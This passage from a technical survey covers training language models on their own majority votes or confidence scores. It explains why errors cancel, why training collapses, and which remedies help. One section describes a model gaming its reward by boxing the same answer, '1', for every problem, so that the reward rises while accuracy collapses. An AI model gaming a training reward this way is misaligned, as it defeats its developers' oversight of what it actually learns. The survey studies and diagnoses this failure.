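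The improvement carries over to other problems. Models that Zuo and colleagues trained on one benchmark also got better at the others. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three ordinary training sets and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With training problems from MATH or older AIME contests, rewarding the most common answer worked about as well as rewarding the true answer. With the harder DAPO set, accuracy was similar under both rewards at first, but under the most-common-answer reward it peaked at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers, then collapsed.

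Later runs of Self-Rewarded Training cover more models. The table gives their MATH-500 accuracy at the end of training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) read these values from a chart and report them in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

| Model | Before | True answers | Majority vote | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 78% | 78.5% | about 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 92% |
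| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.0% | 47.5% | 46.4% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 86.5% | 71% | 55% |

The shares for Llama and DeepSeek are uncertain because using the true answers added only 4 to 6 points. The Qwen3 run, on DAPO, is the clearest sign that voting can fall well short of the true answers.

### How a wrong vote can give mostly right rewards

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was usually wrong, yet using it as the label for training helped. Zuo and colleagues explain this by counting how many rewards were correct instead of how many labels were. Even when the label is wrong, a different wrong answer correctly gets no reward.

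Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to the earlier path problem, whose answer is 12. Four end in 13, two end in 12, and the other ten are scattered over different numbers, so 13 wins the vote.

| Final answer | Solutions | Reward from the vote | Reward from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Something else | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but 10 of the 16 rewards are right, because a wrong answer that matches neither 12 nor 13 gets a 0 whichever one the program compares it with. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

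"TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels (the model's most common answers) were correct, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's outputs, so even when it was wrong, few incorrect solutions received a reward of 1. Later in training, label accuracy rarely rose above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

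The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model solved only about 13% of the problems per attempt. A program that gave every solution 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the worked case, that program would get 14 of 16 rewards right, more than the vote does. The effect on training depends on which rewards are wrong. Here the vote rewards the four solutions ending in 13 and not the two correct ones, so this update alone would teach the model to answer 13, as a wrong answer key would. Lucky hits explain why a wrong vote does limited damage, but not why the model improves.

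TTRL took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 83.4% on MATH-500, although the original model's most common answer was right on only 66.4% of the problems. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, training on votes could at best make the model always give its original most common answer, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 66.4%. Learning to finish answers could account for some of the difference. The rest would have to come from what the model learned on other problems.

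### Why errors can cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to look at one problem at a time, because a training step adds up the gradients from many problems and makes a single change to weights they all share. They found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 of the problems they analyzed had a wrong majority answer. They estimate that the update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of these, because of the other problems' gradients.

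They compare the update from votes, $G_{\text{vote}}$, with the update that true answers would have given on the same solutions, $G_{\text{true}}$:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\, G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the part of the true update that the vote fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$, perpendicular to the true update, is the misdirection. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection pushes the model somewhere that the true answers would not. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

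$$\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}.$$

At the start of training, Qwen3-4B has $\beta = -0.055$ and $R = 0.43$, which gives a cosine of 0.93. After 20 steps of training on votes, it has $\beta = 0.02$ and $R = 0.24$, which gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of about 14 degrees.

How large $R$ is depends on whether the errors point the same way. Vectors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Vectors with a common component add up in proportion to their number. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch has wrong labels, and that the errors and the true gradients are about equally long. The formula is then

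$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g},$$

where $\rho_g$ measures how well the true gradients of different problems line up, and $\rho_e$ does the same for the errors.

A larger batch averages out errors that differ from problem to problem, but does little to reduce errors that problems share. With 40% wrong labels, $\rho_g = 0.02$ and a batch of 256, $R \approx 0.26$ if the errors have no common direction. A batch a hundred times larger lowers $R$ to 0.03. If the errors line up as well as the true gradients do, so that $\rho_e$ is also 0.02, $R$ is about 0.45 for the smaller batch and still 0.40 for the larger one.

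The measured values were close to the favorable case. On problems where Qwen3-4B's majority answer was right, true gradients had an average alignment of 0.022. The vote's errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about what random rewards produced.

Wilson and colleagues then checked the direction of the update on five models. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different problems, so the team first split the problems in half and measured how well true answers agreed with themselves. They then compared votes on one half with true answers on the other. The last column corrects for the noise from having a limited number of problems and estimates the cosine for a very large batch. (Sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.)

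| Model | True answers with true answers | Votes with true answers | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

These figures leave out problems on which every solution would get the same reward from true answers. When none of the model's solutions is correct, true answers give no update, but a vote can still reward a wrong answer. When the team included all 256 problems for Qwen3-4B, the corrected cosine was 0.985, but $R$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Votes on problems that are too hard for the model therefore add a good deal of noise, even if that noise has no consistent direction.

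In one test, researchers deliberately corrupted the rewards to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. On Qwen3-1.7B, randomly flipping 20% of the true rewards left the corrected cosine at about 1. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. This agrees with the experiments on faulty checkers, where systematic errors did the most harm.

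Cancellation within a batch probably can't explain all of the earlier results. For three models, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction of the true gradients begins to dominate at 37 to 66 problems per batch. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Self-Rewarded Training used 16 per step. In those runs, errors would have had to cancel over many steps instead.

### True answers still ended ahead

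Even if each update moves the model in the right direction, training on majority votes and training on true answers give different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same problems with each method and tested both models on MATH-500 after 20 steps. With one attempt per problem, accuracy rose by 23.7 points after training on votes and by 26.2 points after training on true answers. When the models were scored on their most common answer among 64 attempts, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers.

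So training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting, which is called sharpening. It also corrected some wrong majority answers. Of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were not used in training, 66 started with a wrong majority answer and 68 with a correct one. After training on votes, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities became correct, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and 3 of the 68 correct ones became wrong.

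Wilson and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the gap. Doubling the batch didn't close it, as one would expect if misdirection within a batch isn't the cause. Errors from different steps do line up slightly, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true gradients, so they build up a little faster than they would by chance. The labels also have to come from the current model's votes. When the team relabeled the step-20 solutions using the untrained model's votes, the labels were almost as accurate, but the update delivered only 63% of the true one, compared with 98% for current votes.

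The training runs lasted 26 steps and used one Qwen model, so they provide little evidence about long training. The paper predicts that voting will fail when the same mistake affects many problems, as with a widespread misconception, or when repeated training on the same problems lets errors accumulate.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. A reward for confidence does not, because it depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. For a solution $y$ with $|y|$ tokens and a vocabulary $V$ of $|V|$ possible tokens, it is

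$$C(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{v \in V} \log\bigl(|V|\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. If every token is equally likely, each logarithm is zero and so is the score. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The method puts this score where GRPO would put the exact-match reward, so solutions that the model wrote more confidently than others in the group become more likely.

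*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses a closely related signal, low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens instead of spreading it over many. The paper reports gains on Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with three different rewards:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
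|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty was slightly worse in mathematics and better in programming, which the training data didn't cover. The authors think it generalizes better because it rewards the whole text and not just the answer. Their most dramatic result was a rise on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that model had mostly produced repetitive text before training, so the rise is weaker evidence about reasoning.

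In other comparisons, the rewards perform about equally well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, trained Qwen3-4B on old AIME problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. The model scored 64.5% before training, 71.7% after training with true answers, 71.1% with TTRL's vote and 71.5% with a low-entropy reward. Their own reward, which scores only how the reasoning steps connect, gave 72.2%. Since four such different rewards gave results within about a point of each other, the gain probably depends more on the model than on the reward.

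According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), confidence rewards work under two conditions: the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. The second condition is harder to rely on, because a preference for confident writing applies to every problem, so the errors it causes don't cancel out. After adjusting for length, Wilson and colleagues found that the corrected cosine between self-certainty updates and true updates was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

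In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) object to voting and confidence rewards because both come entirely from the model's own outputs. If the model is consistently or confidently wrong, the reward reinforces the mistake. They propose scoring each response by the probability a second model assigns to it, but have tested this on general instructions, not mathematics.

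### Models that also write the problems

Voting removes the need for answers but not for problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver tries to solve them. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and if $\hat p$ is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

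$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. A problem that splits the Solver's answers five to five earns 1, one with eight in agreement earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing.

After a few training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains on them using the most common answer as the label. The two then take turns, each frozen while the other trains.

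Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. Training on problems from an untrained Challenger raised the average only to 45.0%, so most of the gain depended on training the Challenger. Ordinary training on problems with human-supplied answers raised it slightly higher, to 50.6%. Two models derived from Llama gained only 2 to 3 points.

The labels got worse as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues checked them against answers from two stronger models, which can also be wrong:

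| Round | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% |

The Solver kept improving through the third round, when half its labels were wrong according to Gemini, but got worse in the fourth. Label accuracy alone doesn't predict when the decline begins. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse after the first round, with 70.6% of its labels correct.

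Votes are most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but R-Zero rewards its Challenger most for problems on which they don't. When Huang and colleagues let a model write extra questions in 2022, they kept only those with a highly confident answer. Those labels are more likely to be correct, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which all the solutions agree. A split vote can also mean that the problem is ambiguous or has no answer. R-Zero removes some of these problems by requiring at least three answers to agree, and dropping the filter lowered the mathematics average by 1.7 points.

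Using one model for both roles made the labels even worse, with 32.6% correct by the third round. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Two other systems use some outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a little human guidance to the loop, and *Absolute Zero* (2025) has the model pose programming tasks, so that running code can replace the vote. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) pools the votes of several Solver variants, which can correct a mistake that only one variant makes but not one they all share. It also rewards the Challenger for problems on which the variants disagree.

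## Why does training without an answer key collapse, and what prevents it?

When a model trains on its own majority votes or its own confidence, accuracy often rises for a few hundred steps and then collapses while the reward keeps rising. He et al. compared many rewards that need no answer key and attributed this collapse to sharpening, in which each update makes the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer is right.

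### How a preference becomes a certainty

Take a single problem, and let $p$ be the probability that a sampled solution ends in the model's most common answer. The majority-vote reward gives those solutions 1 and all others 0. As in GRPO, a penalty weighted by $\beta$ discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, which here is the model just before the update. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of the majority answer is

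$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 2.72. If the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time, the update raises this to $1.087/(1.087+0.6) \approx 0.64$. The next three updates raise it to 0.83, 0.93, and 0.97.

A real training step covers only part of the distance from $p$ to $p'$. If it covers a share $\eta = 0.1$, the first update raises $p$ from 0.40 to about 0.42. He and colleagues prove that $p$ still converges to 1 under two assumptions:

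- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- The share $\eta$ never drops below some fixed positive number.

As $p$ approaches 1, the gap $1-p$ shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. If every step goes all the way to $p'$, that factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 in the example. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is about 0.94. All other answers end up with probability 0. The relative probabilities of the solutions that reach the majority answer don't change, so training doesn't make a careful derivation more likely relative to a sloppy one.

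In the proof, the penalty is relative to the latest model. If it were relative to the original model, $p$ would stop at 0.64 in the example. But this penalty is usually very weak. Shafayat and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1000}$.

Confidence rewards also sharpen the model's distribution over solutions. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a solution's probability under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the best update squares every probability and rescales the results, so probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26.

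To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 votes per step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the votes. The same answer remained the most common throughout training, and after 50 steps it had at least 98.5% of the votes on every problem.

In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its original answer, right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. On the two problems where the answer became right, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, even though the model's most likely solution was not.

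Sharpening therefore helps only if the model initially preferred the right answer. If each problem were sharpened separately, accuracy would match that of the original vote, which would be an improvement for most models. The theorem explains why wrong answers become fixed, but accuracy can fall below its starting point only if training on some problems also worsens the answers to others.

### Early gains, then collapse

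This does happen on a large training set. He et al. trained the same small model on the 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers, or slightly better. Then test accuracy fell while agreement with the vote kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of rewards that matched the true ones dropped from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps.

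The team then tried five rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly every setting eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
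|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution | Answers became too short | Each extra token lowers the product. At 0.99 per token, 10 tokens give 0.90 and 100 give 0.37. |
| Low entropy, or average log-probability | The model repeated itself | Repeated text is easy to predict, so it improves the average. |
| Majority vote, or self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually | The vote ignores individual tokens, and self-certainty favors likely text less aggressively. |

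He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their evidence is strong for a small base model trained on a large dataset, but weaker in general. In another of their runs, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while almost none were correct by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model of the same size.

They use this difference to predict which models will benefit from ordinary RLVR. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from majority voting are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with true answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. However, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the comparison may mostly separate weak models from strong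 ones. The test also requires true answers to determine how many rewards are correct, although the authors describe it as needing no answer key.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that a model's earlier training matters. They trained models on eight problems, using true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come close to its highest training reward, and by then had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The models that learned the training problems fastest often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. A Llama base model failed to improve with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards from its own outputs, but it improved in all three settings after more mathematical pretraining followed by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

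### Why small sets are safer

The size of the training set also matters. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer problems but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

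A likely reason is that the updates stop, because a problem gives no signal once all its solutions agree with the vote. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches this point on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original after 600 steps as the one trained on 32.

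Training on a small set of problems doesn't ruin the model's other answers, even when the majority votes are wrong. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model strongly favored a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers to these problems was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. This helps explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, can work when training on a large set of problems fails.

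### How a model hacks a vote

A reward based on voting depends only on whether a solution's answer agrees with the answers of other solutions to the same problem. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore gets the highest possible reward.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to give the same answer to different questions in the DAPO run that Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped, and the model moved sharply away from the original. One example asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Each must be the square of a multiple of 5 no larger than 44, so the answer is 8. Before training, the model began reasoning sensibly but ran out of space. After 1,200 steps, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. It also boxed 1 for the other prompts, with different scraps of text around it.

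Majority voting rewards this model on every problem because 1 always wins the vote, whereas an answer key would reward it only when 1 is correct. The theorem's first assumption has also failed by then, since 1 can't have been the model's most common answer to every problem before training. The collapse therefore involves more than sharpening the model toward its original most common answer to each problem.

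Developers can't detect collapse from the reward alone, because it rises both when a model improves and when the model exploits the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite another run in which the accuracy of the sampled solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. A developer could catch the crudest form of this exploitation without an answer key by checking whether the model has started giving the same answer to unrelated problems.

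### Correct answers lost behind a rising average

Training can also make a model lose some correct answers while its average accuracy improves. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of ten problems 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With 64 votes, the wrong answer will win about a third of the time. If training settles on the right answer for seven problems and the wrong one for three, average accuracy rises from 45% to 70%. But the model can no longer solve those three problems, which before training it would almost certainly have solved at least once in eight attempts.

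In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during TTRL with three models. Overall, the models got substantially worse at 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from almost never solved to solved at least half the time. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

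The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% exaggerates the imbalance. A problem counts as "degraded" if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. It counts as "learned" only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so a rise from 20% to 100% doesn't count.

The losses are also hard to reconcile with the average scores. Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model's degraded problems lost 63 points on average. If that average holds for 53.8% of MATH-500, these losses alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and none of the other large groups gained enough to offset this. Yet the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints or scoring methods. They are stronger evidence that averages can hide losses than of the exact size of those losses.

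Among the Llama model's MATH-500 problems that ended with a wrong answer winning, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the period before the correct answer disappears the extinction window. As a warning sign, they use the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while no answer has a secure lead and falls once one dominates, often before test accuracy drops. But it also falls when the correct answer wins, so it can show that the vote has settled but not whether the result is correct.

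### Can errors cancel and still cause a collapse?

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in majority votes largely cancel across a batch, so the update is close to the one true answers would give. This is consistent with a theorem that every wrong majority locks in, because the theorem covers training on one problem alone. In a large batch, a problem's own gradient hardly affects the model's output on that problem, so the other problems can correct a wrong majority before it locks in.

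He and colleagues saw a small example of this when they trained separately on six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right, but this is limited evidence because those two had also become right when the model trained on them directly.

Errors cancel only when they point in unrelated directions, and Wilson and colleagues measured this cancellation only over short runs. A model that habitually answers 1 makes the same error across problems. In the earlier example with 40% wrong labels and a batch of 256, the misdirection $R$ was 0.26 when the errors had no common direction. If they had an alignment of 0.2, $R$ would be about 1.2, and a larger batch wouldn't reduce it. The true signal probably also weakens over time, because problems that the model always solves no longer contribute to the update.

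Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that wrong votes eventually do harm. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, and the votes became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. When they used the answer key to leave out every problem with a wrong vote, training stayed stable.

Both accounts can therefore hold at different stages of training. Early on, in a large and varied batch, wrong votes act mostly as noise. Over hundreds of steps, the model can develop errors that many problems share, and these add up. This is an inference from separate experiments. Measuring how closely the errors align just before a collapse would test it.

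### Remedies that add no outside information

One remedy is to collect the votes only once, before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. A model that always answers 1 would now earn a reward only on problems where the stored answer is 1. However, the labels can't improve with the model, and Wilson and colleagues found that old votes provide much less of the true update than current ones.

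Freezing a confidence scorer doesn't give the same protection. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model began to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the model kept working for all 150 steps. A model can match a stored answer only by giving that answer, but many kinds of text may get a high confidence score.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the third of DAPO where the original model's votes agreed most. The model didn't collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was similar to that from training with true answers on the full set. However, its reward soon settled at around 0.9, so it had little left to learn from most groups. The authors note that longer training could still end in collapse.

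Other methods make the vote harder to win. Co-rewarding, which He and colleagues list as Co-Reward, has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version. A solution gets one point for each majority answer it matches. If the majority answer to the path problem is 13 for the original wording and 12 for the rephrased one, solutions ending in either number get one point, so the update favors neither. If both majorities are 12, solutions ending in 12 get two points. This helps when a mistake depends on the wording, but not when the model makes the same mistake on both versions.

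CoVo looks at the reasoning as well. It measures how consistently a solution's intermediate steps lead to its final answer, and how much they waver towards other answers. For the set $\mathcal{G}$ of solutions that share a final answer, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\left\lVert \sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Con}_i \,\bigl(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\bigr)\right\rVert,$$

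where $\mathrm{Con}_i$ is the consistency of solution $i$ and $\mathrm{Vol}_i$ its volatility. Each solution acts as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. Two arrows of length 0.8 pointing the same way give a reward of 0.8. If they are at right angles, they give only 0.57. An answer therefore earns more if its solutions are consistent and behave alike, but a model can also reason consistently towards a wrong answer.

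Lin and colleagues try to protect correct answers while they still have some votes. Their method, TTRL-Guard, lowers the reward when a problem's winning answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to runners-up with enough votes, and often skips problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. On MATH-500, it reduced the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy on four tests was 2 to 5 points higher than with plain TTRL, depending on the model. But a runner-up can also be wrong, and the experiments used only small test sets.

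Gupta and Joshi conclude that remedies of this kind delay collapse but can't correct a vote that is systematically wrong. The remedies can detect disagreement or instability, but a model that is wrong in the same way every time shows neither.

### Adding a little checking

The easiest outside information to obtain is a small set of labeled problems that the model never trains on. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several tests, so holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to choose when to stop training. Stopping early preserves the gains but doesn't let the model improve further.

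Wang and colleagues put labels into the training itself, buying them for a chosen 20% of problems. They look for problems where a wrong vote would mislead the model most. If $A$ is the list of advantages that the true answer would give and $\tilde A$ the list from the vote, this corrective advantage gap is

$$\lVert A - \tilde A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}.$$

Suppose that of eight solutions to the path problem, four end in 13, two in the correct answer, 12, and two in other numbers. Grading against the true answer gives the two correct solutions an advantage of +1.73 each and the others −0.58. Grading by majority vote gives the four ending in 13 an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. The gap between the two sets of advantages is about 5.0. If no solution were correct, the true advantages would all be 0 and the gap would be 2.8. If the vote were right, the gap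 would be 0. The measure is therefore higher for problems on which the model has found the right answer but outvoted it.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to predict it from the sampled solutions. In each batch, CARE keeps the votes that seem most reliable, buys answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. The team trained on DAPO and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests:

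| Model | Votes only | Labels for a random 20% | Labels for a chosen 20% (CARE) | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labels for a random fifth of the problems hardly helped, while CARE achieved 55% to 88% of the improvement that full labels gave over votes. Dropping doubtful votes was important to this result. When the team labeled the problems with the largest true gaps but kept the votes on all the others, the models did worse than with CARE. Random labeling also worked better when the models trained only on the labeled problems.

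A program, rather than a person, can supply evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second language model turn each solution's calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts as more than one vote (five in their best setting). Suppose four solutions answer 13 and two answer 12. If only one solution passes the check, and its answer is 12, then 12 wins by six votes to four.

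This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and it beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. For that model, only about a quarter of the solutions that passed the check were correct, and about half of the correct ones failed it. But the reported error rates imply that only about 13% of all solutions were correct, so passing roughly doubled the chance that a solution was right. That makes the check useful as extra weight in a vote. Discarding every solution that failed, including about half of the correct ones, worked less well.

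The gain didn't depend entirely on a second model. When the model being trained wrote its own checking programs, accuracy on AIME was 16.7% for the Qwen2.5 model and, for two others, nearly as high as with the separate checker. The largest improvement came on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, where a solver can check the answer exactly. On these puzzles, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checked voting raised it to 78.5%. But Liao and colleagues trained their mathematics models only on small test sets, so their results don't show whether the checks would prevent a collapse on a large one.

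The strongest check is a formal proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that tests the voted answer with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. For one model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 35.40% after training with this check and 35.56% after training with true answers. Results were similarly close for two other models. The method can still accept wrong answers because a model translates the problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof proves the wrong statement. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong.

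## When can a program check an answer that nobody knows in advance?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If a problem asks for a prime above 100, a program can test whether 103 is prime without a stored list of acceptable answers. Such a program, called a property check, tests whether an answer has the required property instead of comparing it with a reference answer. It can accept every valid answer, including ones that nobody had thought of. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't reward an answer just because the model often gives it.

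### Checking an antiderivative

Suppose a problem asks for an antiderivative of $\sin x\cos x$, which is a function whose derivative is $\sin x\cos x$. Differentiation follows fixed rules that a program can apply to almost any formula, while integration usually means trying one method after another. Three solutions might end in these answers:

$$\tfrac12\sin^2 x, \qquad -\tfrac12\cos^2 x, \qquad -\tfrac14\cos 2x.$$

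All three are correct, but they are different functions. The first is ½ more than the second, and that constant disappears in differentiation. An answer checker with the first as its reference would subtract the second, get ½ instead of 0, and mark the second wrong. A property check differentiates each answer, gets $\sin x\cos x$ every time, and accepts all three.

The program still has to recognize that two formulas are equal, which isn't always possible. It can compare numbers instead. If $F$ is an antiderivative of $f$, then

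$$F(b) - F(a) = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx.$$

Between 1 and 1.1, each of the three answers rises by about 0.0431, which matches the numerical integral of $\sin x\cos x$. The wrong answer $\tfrac12\sin x$ rises by only 0.0249.

A test at a few points can accept a wrong answer. Suppose the function to integrate is $|x|$ and the model answers $x^2/2$, which is right for positive $x$ but has the wrong sign for negative $x$. If the program tests five short intervals chosen at random between −10 and 10, about one time in 32 all five will be on the positive side and the answer will pass. A tolerance of 1% also accepts any correct answer multiplied by 1.005. Neither error matters much in training, because the first is rare and a model would have to find the correct answer before it could exploit the second.

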